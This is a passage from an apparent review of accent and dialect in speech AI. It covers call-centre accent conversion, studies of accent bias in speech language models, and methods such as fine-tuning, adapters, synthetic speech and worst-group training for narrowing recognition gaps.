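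Accent-conversion software could also make abuse worse. Babel and Cardoso report that, in call-centre agents' experience, customers become abusive when they decide an accent is fake, which can happen when the wording doesn't match it. Conversion changes the accent but not the vocabulary or grammar, so a customer might decide the accent is fake if an agent uses an Indian English expression in an American accent.

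Changing agents' accents also raises a question of honesty. In April 2026 parliamentary testimony published by the Government of Canada, a union representative said that at least one of the country's three big telecoms companies was using AI to hide the accents of agents abroad, leaving customers unsure whom they were talking to. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* (2026) identifies the company as Telus, citing a newspaper report. Telus told Canadian HR Reporter that it does not currently use the tool on calls with its own Canadian subscribers, and promised clearer disclosure. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, told the same magazine that companies should inform customers, as they do when they record calls, and let agents decide whether to use the software. Some agents might gain confidence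 from it, while others see their accent as part of their heritage.

Disclosure and choice would not satisfy Maitra (2025), in *Voice AI and Hermeneutical Injustice at the Border*. In philosophy, hermeneutical injustice occurs when people have too little say in shaping the ideas that they and others use to make sense of their lives, and so struggle to understand or explain their own experience.

Maitra applies this to the idea of a competent call-centre agent. Every job comes with expectations about how to look and sound, and agents have long tried to work out what American customers expect and to perform it. Accent conversion replaces their individual judgements with an algorithm that imposes much the same voice on everyone. As more agents use it, people come to associate competence with that voice. Agents who refuse the software, or whose employers don't provide it, then find it harder to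 be taken seriously and perhaps to think of themselves as good at their jobs.

If Maitra is right, letting agents opt out protects them less than it seems to, because customers will compare those who opt out with colleagues who sound American. But agents were under pressure to sound American before the software existed. *Sanas's AI White Voice*, a research project at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes that call-centre workers often go through accent training and adopt American names. Software that changes their accent could be a relief to workers who already have to put one on for eight hours a day.

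The argument depends on whether conversion makes the expectation stronger, and Maitra doesn't yet have evidence that it does. The paper is three pages long and draws on patents and advertising, with interviews still to come. A study could test this by following agents who don't use the software and checking whether their customer ratings fall after their colleagues start using it.

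## How models that hear accents judge and answer the speaker

A speech language model could judge users by their accents even when it understands every word, as customers sometimes do with call-centre agents. For example, a Londoner and a Vietnamese learner of English might each ask a voice agent how to negotiate a pay rise. The agent could transcribe both questions perfectly but give the Londoner a detailed plan and the learner a few platitudes. A recognition test would miss this difference because the word error rate would be 0% for both speakers.

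### The matched-guise method

Human listeners pose a similar problem for researchers, because they may not admit to a prejudice or even know they have it. To get round this, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal recorded bilingual people speaking French and English in the 1960s. They then asked listeners to rate the intelligence, dependability and other traits of what seemed to be different speakers. Because each pair of recordings came from one person, a difference in the ratings had to come from the language and not from that person's natural voice. Sociolinguists have since used this matched-guise method for dialects and accents.

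*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites several findings on how people treat speakers with different accents and dialects. Callers who sounded Black or Mexican American were less likely to get appointments to view housing in mostly white areas. Listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be less trustworthy and more criminal when the alibi was in African American English.

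A model is in some ways easier to test than a person. The first recording doesn't affect its response to the second, so researchers can test it on thousands of pairs, and they can use voice cloning to produce the guises.

### Prejudice against written dialect

Hofmann and colleagues first applied the method to text. They gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard English, and had the models predict what each writer was like. None of the texts mentioned race. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart has "I am" instead.

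For three families of older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. These adjectives were also among the five that Americans most often chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. But when the researchers directly asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive. Training these two models on human feedback seems to have changed their descriptions of a named group without changing how they responded to its dialect.

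The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty more often if the defendant's statement was in African American English. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results.

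These models are now old, and a test on text cannot show how a model responds to an accent. The test is still relevant to voice agents, because an accurate recogniser passes dialect grammar on to the language model. Habitual *be* and a missing *is* were among the features that triggered the stereotypes. A recogniser that changes "she happy" to "she is happy" hides the missing *is* from the language model, so more accurate recognition could expose some speakers to more prejudice.

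### Scoring the speaker

A company could use a speech language model to score automated job interviews on both content and delivery. If two applicants say the same words and one gets a lower content score, the model is clearly biased. A lower delivery score is harder to interpret, because some listeners need more effort to follow an unfamiliar accent. ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026) suggests that platforms like TED should add good subtitles to talks by people with non-native accents, to make listening easier for the audience. But a model that transcribes a speaker well isn't having trouble following the accent. If it still gives that speaker a low delivery score, it might have learned from its training data how people tend to describe such accents. An employer who used the score to screen applicants could easily mistake it for a measure of how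 clearly they speak.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) looked at free-form answers instead of scores in *VIBE*. They tested 12 models, mostly small, on Speech Accent Archive recordings of 406 second-language speakers, who had six first languages between them and all read the same paragraph. The models suggested hobbies for the speaker, made up a story for them, profiled them as a customer in a luxury shop, considered them for a television role, or reviewed them as a job candidate. Another language model extracted details such as the hobbies or the recommended pay, and a human checker agreed with 97% of these details.

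To measure bias, the researchers compared the mix of answers that each group received:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 - 1/G} \times \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left| P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v) \right|$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $P_g(v)$ is the share of group $g$'s answers that are $v$, and $\bar{P}(v)$ is the average of that share across groups. Suppose there are two groups, and a model suggests cooking to 60% of one and 40% of the other, and hiking to everyone else. The score is 20. It would be 0 if both groups got the same mix, and 100 if they had no answers in common.

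The table gives the average score for accent and the number of models, out of 12, with a statistically significant effect. The researchers repeated the test on L2-Arctic, which has fewer speakers (24) but 400 sentences from each.

| Task | Speech Accent Archive: score | Significant | L2-Arctic: score | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 | 7 |
| Luxury shop | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 8 |
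| Story | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Television role | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Job candidate | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |

Part of each score is due to chance, because even randomly chosen groups would get slightly different answers. One version of Google's Gemma scored 16.4 for hobbies on the Speech Accent Archive, which was not significant, while Step-Audio 2 mini's score of 5.6 was. The number of significant results is therefore a better guide to whether accent matters at all than the averages are.

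The scores also don't show which group, if any, gets worse answers. Suggesting different hobbies to Korean and Russian speakers may reflect a stereotype, but neither group necessarily gets worse advice. Since the study compares learners only with one another, a model that gave all of them equally worse answers than native speakers would score 0.

The wording of the prompts probably affects the answers too. The hobby prompt instructs the model to rely on "the implicit context from the audio", which encourages it to guess about the speaker. A user who asked for weekend ideas without that instruction might get answers that depend less on accent.

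Lin and colleagues warn that the low scores for job candidates may not be reassuring, because most models gave nearly everyone the same review, with middling competence and average pay. Four models scored exactly 0 on the Speech Accent Archive. This may be due to the recordings, in which speakers read out a request to fetch things from a shop, giving a recruiter almost nothing to assess. A real interview answer would leave a model more room to treat candidates differently.

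The study's largest score was 46, which a model called DeSTA received for hobbies when the researchers compared women's voices with men's. By the researchers' formula, that score means the two groups' answers overlap by 54%, although the researchers write that the answers barely overlap.

### Answering the speaker

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speaker's accent affects the help a voice agent gives. They cloned a male and a female voice for each of six accents and had each of the 12 voices ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Three models each answered both versions of every question, for a total of 2,880 replies.

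Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged the replies without knowing who had asked. It did so in three ways, and eighteen people also ranked replies:

| Judge | Task | Result for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Score each reply from 1 to 5 | No significant difference between accents |
| Gemini | Choose between two replies | Eastern European accents won 142 times and lost 192 times, a significant difference |
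| Gemini | Pick the best and worst of six | No accent significantly different from Mainstream US English |
| People | Pick the best and worst of four | Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below Mainstream US English |

The human raters' rankings imply that a rater would prefer a reply to the US accent over one to the Eastern European accent about 64% of the time. But replies to Indian accents ranked highest, and replies to Southern British accents ranked slightly below those to Latin American ones, so the order did not simply follow prestige.

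Unhelpful replies were usually polite. Gemini rated the replies equally respectful in 88% of its comparisons. Those it rated 1 or 2 for helpfulness were mostly generic and short, with a median length of 269 characters, against 517 for those rated 4 or 5. A user who got a vague but friendly answer would have no reason to suspect that someone else got a better one.

The study's main weakness is that it represents each combination of accent and gender with a single voice. The Eastern European woman's voice got the least helpful replies, with an average score of 3.15, and the Southern British woman's got the most helpful, at 3.62. But the models could have been responding to something about the first voice other than its accent or gender, or to a flaw in the voice clone. The study would need more speakers to rule this out, because having more people rate the same replies would not help.

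Recognition errors may also explain part of the difference. Two of the models transcribed all six accents about equally well, with error rates of 6% to 9%. The third, LFM2-Audio, had an error rate of 57% on the Eastern European accent and 15% on the Southern British one, partly because it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. Its helpfulness scores for those two accents differed by 0.59 points. Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies overall, had a gap of only 0.14 points between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring accents.

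Accent makes less difference when a question has one right answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) turned 400 multiple-choice exam questions into speech with synthetic American, British and Indian accents. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80% to 82% right with every voice. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 0.75 to 4.5 points, so the order generally mattered more than the accent.

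A model can have similar overall accuracy in American and Indian accents but get different questions right in each. Wei and colleagues measured how consistently each of nine models answered when only the accent or the speaker's gender changed. Agreement was generally between 0.4 and 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a fair number of answers depended on the voice.

Scoring speakers and answering them should be treated as separate tasks. An accent should not affect a score for what somebody said, but it can help a model answer a question. If a speaker with a British accent asks who won the football, the model can reasonably guess that they mean soccer. The accent does not justify giving the same speaker a vaguer answer about a pay rise. The harm also differs, because an employer may reject an applicant over a single score, while someone who gets a poor answer can at least ask a follow-up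 question. A good result on one task is therefore little evidence about the other, and a company that uses one model for both needs to test both.

### Whether better hearing means more bias

Models may show small accent effects partly because they are bad at recognising accents. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked three models to name the accent in 180 recordings, the models were right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They answered "Mainstream US English" for 171 of the recordings. A model could still respond to an accent it cannot name, but one that recognises accents reliably would have more to base a stereotype on.

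Research on gender suggests this is a real risk. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,370 recordings, in pairs where a woman and a man said the same thing. The speakers in each pair were matched for accent, so the study did not measure the effect of accent. For each recording, the model had to choose which of two terms fitted the speaker better, such as *lawyer* or *legal assistant*.

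Models that were poor at telling women's voices from men's showed little stereotyping, while better ones tended to show more. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender 99% of the time, and its odds of giving the speaker the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. When the researchers replaced the recordings with text and a typically male or female name, the ratio fell to about 1.3. This may be because a name is a weaker signal than a voice, but users also can't leave out their voice as easily as their name.

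Holtermann and colleagues also lowered the pitch of the highest voices in the recordings to match the lowest, and the difference in the adjectives the models chose disappeared. This is good evidence that pitch itself affected the choice. A similar experiment for accent would be harder, because an accent involves many sounds as well as rhythm.

If accent works like gender, tests on models that barely detect accents will underestimate the bias of later models. Eight models are too few to be confident about this, and those with the strongest bias also tended to be larger and more capable overall. Developers can check by repeating the same accent tests whenever a new model is better at identifying where speakers come from.

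### What synthetic accents can prove

Synthetic voices make it easy to keep the words the same, so any consistent difference in a model's answers must come from the sound, which includes flaws in the synthesis as well as the accent. A finding of no difference is even harder to interpret, because the accent may have been too weak for the model to detect. Michel and colleagues found that listeners do not always hear a synthetic voice's accent as the one it is labeled with.

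Wei and colleagues tried to address this problem by cloning the voices of three real speakers, one for each English accent in their study. The results were much the same as with fully synthetic voices. But they made the clones with Chatterbox, which weakened Singaporean speakers' accents in other research, so the check may have the same problem.

Recordings of real people avoid this problem, but they differ in fluency, pace and microphone quality as well as accent. Synthetic voices may therefore understate the effect of accent, while human recordings may overstate it.

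A more convincing test would return to Lambert's original design and recruit people who speak naturally in two accents. Someone who grew up in Newcastle and now works in London, for example, might use a different accent in each place. Each person would record the same questions twice in each accent. Comparing a model's answers to two recordings in the same accent would show how much its answers vary anyway, and any further difference between accents would be hard to blame on the speaker's natural voice or the microphone. The test would need a fair number of people for each pair of accents, and it would work less well for second-language accents because most learners cannot switch them off.

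### When the words reveal the speaker

One apparent solution is to withhold the speaker's audio from the model that answers. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues argue that developers should consider the principle of least privilege, a security rule that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. A homework helper, for example, could usually work from a transcript instead of the audio. Many users might welcome this. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 44% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as their gender or ethnicity.

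Wei and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Gemma model transcribed each question before answering it, their answers depended less on the speaker's accent and gender. Asking Gemini to reason step by step also made its answers more consistent across accents.

But a transcript removes only the sound, and the words can also disadvantage a group. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that looks for signs of dementia and milder cognitive impairment in speech. A virtual agent asks people about their memories and recent news, and has them describe pictures and read aloud. The study covered 1,395 people in Britain, including 202 multilingual speakers, all healthy, recruited through Somali, Chinese and South Asian community centres.

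Three recognisers showed no significant difference in word error rate between monolingual and multilingual speakers. But the best classifiers wrongly flagged 33.2% of healthy multilingual speakers as impaired, compared with 13.2% of healthy monolingual speakers. The rate was between 28% and 37% in each of the four multilingual groups.

The gap appeared in classifiers that used the transcripts, mainly on questions about memory, verbal fluency tasks and reading aloud. Classifiers that used only acoustic features, such as pitch and voice quality, were about equally accurate for both groups, so the sound of the speakers' voices does not seem to be the cause. However, even acoustic classifiers did worse on multilingual speakers when trained on DementiaBank, an older public dataset.

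The topics people talked about may explain some of the gap. In answers about school and the news, place names were among the words that most distinguished people with dementia. Healthy South Asian participants often mentioned places too, such as Pakistan and Lahore, so a classifier could mistake words that reflect their background for signs of illness. Finding English words under time pressure is also harder for people who speak English as a second language. The gap in the reading task is harder to explain because everybody read the same text. It presumably comes from reading slips or recognition errors.

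Recognition errors could still be a cause even with equal error rates, because the kinds of error may differ between the groups. Even the best recogniser got about 40% of words wrong. If it replaced a monolingual speaker's words with similar ones but a multilingual speaker's with nonsense, only the multilingual speaker's transcript might look like confused speech. The researchers could check this by running the classifiers on the manual transcripts, which existed for 349 participants.

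A more serious problem is that Pahar and colleagues could not recruit any multilingual people with cognitive impairment, because those they found did not speak enough English to complete the test. A clinic could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a multilingual patient. But until someone tests the system on multilingual people with dementia, the clinic wouldn't know how many cases it would miss as a result.

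## What narrows recognition gaps, and at what cost

Developers can make a recogniser more accurate for a dialect or accent by recording more of it, training an existing model further on it, generating artificial recordings of it, or changing which errors training penalises most. Any of these can make the model worse for other speakers, and many studies do not check for this.

### New recordings and who controls them

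In September 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university, announced a project to record African American English. Heldreth wrote in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023) that the partners also wanted a framework for collecting such recordings responsibly. In 2025, they released about 600 hours of speech from 32 states.

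According to Howard University, the team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and the audience could ask difficult questions about privacy. At the end, people could sign up for three weeks of recording. The researchers had found little natural African American English in existing speech data, partly because many Black users change how they speak when they talk to a machine. If so, collecting more audio from voice assistants would mostly capture this adjusted speech and would not solve the problem.

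Howard owns the recordings and decides who gets a licence. Google may use them to improve its products, but at first the only others with access are researchers at historically Black colleges and universities. This lets an institution with ties to the speakers refuse requests for the data, which is not possible with most speech datasets. But Howard could hardly remove the recordings' influence from a model that Google had already trained. Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Howard's announcement gives no error rates, so it does not show how much the recordings help African American users or whether they affect anyone else.

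Recording speech is often easier than transcribing it. *WAXAL* (2026), which describes a large collection of speech in African languages, reports that only about 10 to 17% of the audio has a transcript. The collectors tried to recruit diverse speakers but warn that they may not have captured every dialect.

Some communities restrict who may hear recordings of their language. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) describes software for sorting through archives of such recordings. Training a recogniser on 39 seconds of transcribed speech cut its word error rate on English speech from 36.3% to 19.1%. The test used only 16 minutes of audio, and so little training could hardly teach a model a whole dialect. But the result suggests that a community could adapt a recogniser to its own archive without giving the archive to a company.

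### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of recordings, such as interviews in one dialect. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the model. A cheaper method keeps those numbers fixed and trains a small addition called an adapter. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} AB$$

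in place of a table of numbers $W$. If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million numbers. With $r$ set to 8, $A$ is 1,024 by 8 and $B$ is 8 by 1,024, so training changes only about 16,000. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the adapter affects the model.

Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-LoRA*, adapted a medium-sized Whisper model to African American English with 137 hours of interviews from CORAAL. On interviews from a part of the collection held out of training, the word error rate fell from 17.0% to 9.8% with full fine-tuning and to 10.1% with an ordinary LoRA adapter. The adapter had 829,000 trainable parameters, compared with 764 million for full fine-tuning. Their own design did slightly better than LoRA with about half as many parameters.

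Fine-tuning evidently teaches a model the recording conditions and the transcribers' habits as well as the dialect, so this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that a dialect gap is closing. When Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the phone calls in Switchboard, which include little African American English, the error rate fell even further, from 17.2% to 5.7%. The researchers did not test the adapted model on speakers of other varieties, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

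*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) compares several groups before and after fine-tuning. The team, from the British bank NatWest, recorded 90 people asking about their spending, then fine-tuned two NVIDIA recognisers on other financial queries in various British accents. The table gives word error rates averaged over clean audio and several kinds of noise and distortion.

| Speakers | Nemotron before | Nemotron after | Parakeet before | Parakeet after |
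|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern English | 17.4% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Scottish | 17.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Other British | 19.7% | 16.7% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| Non-British | 18.1% | 16.6% | 16.2% | 16.6% |

Nemotron improved for every group, and most for the "other British" group, which includes Welsh, Northern Irish and Yorkshire speakers. Their gap with Southern English speakers shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9, while Scottish speakers had no gap to begin with. Parakeet improved for the "other British" group but got slightly worse for non-British speakers. With 20 to 26 people in each group, a change of 0.4 points may be chance. Because the training recordings were also financial queries with phone-like sound, some of Nemotron's improvement probably has nothing to do with accent.

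Choosing a different recogniser helped more than fine-tuning. The larger Qwen3-ASR had error rates between 10.2% and 11.8% for all four groups without fine-tuning. But when the researchers fed it audio in one-second chunks, as a live assistant might, its error rate rose to 22.2% for Scottish speakers, compared with about 13% for the other groups. The model and its training were the same in both tests, so the way a product runs its recogniser can also create an accent gap, although Haq and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data, not model design.

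### What the model forgets

Training a model on a dialect can make it worse at what it was trained on before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) first trained a small Whisper model on Modern Standard Arabic, which brought its error rate on that variety down to 45.9%. After they trained it further on Arabic dialects, its error rate on the standard variety averaged 58.7%.

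The loss may not be due to dialect alone. The standard Arabic came from Common Voice volunteers, while the dialect speech came from YouTube, so the model also had to adjust to a different kind of recording. *WaxalNet* (2026) found a similar loss when only the style of speech changed. Fine-tuning a model on spontaneous speech in African languages raised its average error rate on read speech from 36.7% to 42.0%.

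Training an adapter generally causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026), full fine-tuning on the Rwandan language Kinyarwanda raised the error rate on English from 11.1% to 105.5%, while a LoRA adapter raised it only to 12.9%. A dialect is much closer to its standard variety than Kinyarwanda is to English, so full fine-tuning on a dialect would probably do less damage.

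It also matters which part of the recogniser the developers change. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) compares training only the encoder with training only the decoder on Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu:

| Part trained | Character error rate, Lelepa | Word error rate, English |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| Decoder only | 34.7% | 18.3% |

The encoder was the better part to change for learning Lelepa and the worse one for preserving English.

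A developer can avoid this trade-off by keeping the original model and switching on an adapter only for speakers who need it. An adapter for Newcastle speakers would then leave recognition of Londoners unchanged. But somebody has to choose the right adapter for each call, and a wrong choice could make recognition worse than using no adapter.

### Which speech to fine-tune on

Training on speech from only a few people may teach a model their voices as well as their dialect. *Mići Princ* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper on an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in Chakavian, a Croatian dialect. The word error rate fell by about 63% for two speakers who featured heavily in the training recordings, but by only 40% and 45% for two who were absent from them. Testing only on the training speakers would have overstated the benefit for other speakers.

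More recordings of the standard variety do not reliably help dialect speakers. Özyilmaz and colleagues found that training on standard Arabic first made little difference to results for any single dialect. Blaschke and colleagues tested three Whisper models with extra training on Standard German. Only the largest clearly improved at turning dialect speech into Standard German, and the smallest got worse.

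*Dialect Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models on one to seven hours of speech in Indian languages and dialects, then tested them on other dialects. Training on another dialect often worked better than training on a more closely related standard language. For example, models trained on Marwari, a dialect of Rajasthani, did well on the distantly related Kumaoni. Overall, though, training on a dialect correlated only weakly with a lower error rate (−0.20). The advantage may exist because the dialect recordings resemble one another in style or in how people transcribed them.

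Özyilmaz and colleagues also compared separate models for five Arabic dialects with a single model for all of them. On each dialect, the single model was less accurate than the model built for that dialect, by what they put at 8.4% on average, but it was much more accurate than that model on the other four. This makes the single model a good choice when the system doesn't know a caller's dialect in advance.

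### Synthetic accents

When recordings are scarce, developers can generate accented speech. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026) reports a test of this on San Francisco street names. Researchers recorded 78 people in the United States saying names such as *Cesar Chavez* and *Alemany*, and ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 recognisers. On average, the recognisers got 39% of the names wrong. The error rate was 36% for people who spoke only English and 54% for those whose main language was not English. Errors would have sent a taxi an average of 1.3 miles off course for the English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for the other group.

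The researchers then used XTTS, an open multilingual synthesiser, to produce new pronunciations. Given Spanish text with an English name in it, such as "Estoy en Washington", XTTS pronounced *Washington* with Spanish sounds. Fine-tuning Whisper-Base, a small model, on fewer than 1,000 such recordings improved its results by up to 60%, with the largest gains for people whose main language was not English.

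The post describes the 60% both as a reduction in errors and as a rise in accuracy. If a model gets 40% of names right, removing 60% of its errors takes it to 76%, while raising its accuracy by 60% takes it to 64%. The company, which sells computing services for AI, also reports no results on ordinary sentences after fine-tuning. The model may have learned the names more than the accents. Generating the same names in a plain American voice would have shown how much the Spanish sounds contributed.

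Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*. They adapted a synthesiser to one Indian and one Korean speaker of English, using about ten recordings of each. A language model then edited the sounds of American sentences to match each accent, for example by changing the *w* in *will* to a *v*. In the control, the researchers replaced the same share of sounds at random.

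The random changes produced much of the improvement. They made the speech very hard to understand, but a recogniser fine-tuned on it did nearly as well on real Indian speakers as one fine-tuned on the realistic accent. The realistic version had a slightly larger advantage for Korean speakers. Even training speech with the true sounds, rhythm and pitch of an Indian speaker beat the random changes by only about two percentage points. Synthetic speech therefore seems to help mainly by making the recogniser more tolerant of unusual pronunciations. This is encouraging in one respect, because synthesisers often weaken accents and the method apparently does not depend on accurate ones.

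Real recordings still worked better. The table shows word error rates for the two speakers whose voices the researchers copied and for two others with the same accents.

| Speaker | Before | After synthetic speech | After real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, copied | 25.4% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Indian, other | 25.3% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Korean, copied | 28.1% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Korean, other | 20.5% | 13.2% | 11.6% |

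Across all six speakers in the study, synthetic speech gave between about half and four fifths of the improvement that real speech did. It was most useful alongside a few real recordings. With three real recordings of the Indian speaker, adding 500 synthetic ones cut the error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. With more than about eight real recordings, the recogniser did better without the synthetic speech. For the Korean speaker, that threshold was about 25.

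These results come from an older recogniser trained mostly on audiobooks. A current one that already recognises many pronunciations may improve less. The researchers also did not report how accuracy changed for American speakers.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which favours the largest groups. A developer can instead train the model to do as well as possible for the group with the highest loss:

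$$\text{average: } \min_\theta \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{worst group: } \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $p_g$ and $L_g$ are again each group's share of the recordings and its average loss. In the earlier example, cutting standard speakers' errors from 5 to 4 per hundred words lowered the average more than cutting Newcastle speakers' errors from 30 to 15. Under the worst-group objective, the first change leaves the score at 30 and the second lowers it to 15.

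Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses. Repeating recordings from rare accents until every group appears equally often is easier, but *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) warns that the model then tends to overfit, learning those particular recordings too closely.

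A high loss doesn't always mean many errors, however. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) show in *CTC-DRO* that longer recordings tend to have higher losses in a common kind of recogniser. In their tests on groups of languages, plain group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the languages the model recognised best. It raised the error rate for the worst-recognised language in 7 of 14 comparisons and the average error rate in all 14.

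Bartelds and colleagues corrected this by comparing equal amounts of audio from each language and slowing the growth of weights that were already large. The corrected method improved the worst result in all 14 comparisons and the average in 13. In the best case, the highest character error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. The remaining error shows that a better training objective cannot replace missing data. Gains across whole languages also don't guarantee similar gains across accents.

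Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, tested plain group DRO on 26 accent groups, using 40 hours of English conversation. They call the speakers second-language speakers, although the collection also includes first-language varieties. They also tried an objective combining the average loss, the worst group's loss and two other terms. The table gives the error rate averaged equally across groups and the gap between the best and worst groups.

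| Fine-tuning | Whisper-large: average | Gap | SeamlessM4T-medium: average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 points | 67.2% | 42.5 points |
| Average loss | 26.7% | 30.1 points | 40.5% | 50.8 points |
| Worst group only | 33.3% | 37.6 points | 26.8% | 38.2 points |
| Combined | 24.1% | 30.8 points | 29.0% | 29.0 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of Whisper-large's improvement. Training only for the worst group was worse on both measures, and the combined objective lowered average error without narrowing the gap. For SeamlessM4T, a Meta model, the worst-group objective clearly helped. There was so little speech for each accent that a few speakers could determine which group came last, so these results justify trying the method but not relying on it.

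Another approach is to fine-tune a copy of the model for each group and then merge the copies. *InterCorrect* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Fair-Speech for 18 groups defined by age, gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background, and made further corrections for people who belonged to two badly served groups. The best version cut the overall error rate from 7.4% to 5.1%, but widened the gaps between age groups and between socioeconomic groups.

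### Labels, logs and consent

Worst-group training and merging both require a group label for each speaker. Asking people takes time, many decline to answer, and broad labels may hide the speakers who most need help. Software could guess accents instead, but that would create sensitive information about people who never agreed to provide it. A company that identifies a caller's accent to pick an adapter could also store that information or use it to guess the caller's nationality.

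Organising adapters by sound instead of accent may avoid some of this. *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026) describes a recogniser with six adapters, each for a broad type of speech sound, which every accent shares, so the recogniser doesn't need to identify the speaker's accent. On a second-language accent left out of training, its error rate was 12.3% lower in relative terms than that of a model with one ordinary adapter. A developer would still need labels to check which speakers it serves badly.

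Companies with popular voice products could train on their users' accented speech, which would be cheaper than collecting recordings at community events. The recordings would match real use, but users may not expect their speech to become training data, and outsiders could not check who was included. Lin and colleagues also describe the risk that companies take voice actors' recordings without permission to build clones that replace the actors. Recordings of a rare dialect could be misused in the same way, so consent to improve a recogniser should not count as consent to build a synthetic voice.

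### Dialects without an agreed spelling

Fine-tuning needs transcripts, and many dialects have no agreed written form. If one transcriber spells a word three ways, training penalises the model whichever spelling it predicts. The loss on that dialect then stays high however well the model recognises the speech, so worst-group training would keep giving the dialect more weight for no benefit. Özyilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that spelling differences may have inflated their error rates for Arabic dialects.

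Fine-tuning can also make a model too literal. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), a study of speech recognition for British public services, suggests that its fine-tuned models followed local pronunciations more closely but sometimes missed words that context should have made clear. Much of the initially measured error came from differences in transcription style, so the error score alone could not show whether fine-tuning had helped.

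*Beyond WER* (2026) offers a partial solution by training the recogniser to produce two transcripts at once. The first keeps hesitations, false starts and accented pronunciations. The second removes repetitions and replaces "mispronounced" words with the intended ones, but keeps the speaker's sentence structure. A user could choose between them, though calling an accent a mispronunciation still treats the standard variety as the correct one.

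Professional transcribers made mistakes with local foods and bands they didn't know, so the researchers used transcripts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, and a person checked 750 of them. This is much cheaper than finding local transcribers, but a recogniser trained on these transcripts will learn any mistakes Gemini makes with the dialect.

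## What speakers want from voice agents, and which variety an agent should use

In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha and colleagues studied how recognition errors affect people by having 30 African Americans keep a diary of their voice technology use for two weeks. One participant described an awkward moment after Siri called the wrong person. Another sent a message that came out meaning the opposite, which wasted a lot of someone else's time. Errors frustrated 23 of the 30 participants and angered about half. Most blamed the technology, but five blamed the way they had spoken.

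Of the 30 participants, 28 had changed how they talked to get better results. The share is probably lower among African Americans in general, because the researchers chose people who already believed that their speech caused errors. The diaries are better evidence of how changing one's speech feels than of how common it is. Two thirds of the participants said it bothered them, and five felt self-conscious.

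Liang and Wassink surveyed a wider range of speakers between July 2023 and August 2025:

| Site | Participants | Main groups | Felt culturally or racially excluded | Found it took physical effort | Felt self-conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | African American | 44% | 28% | 17% |
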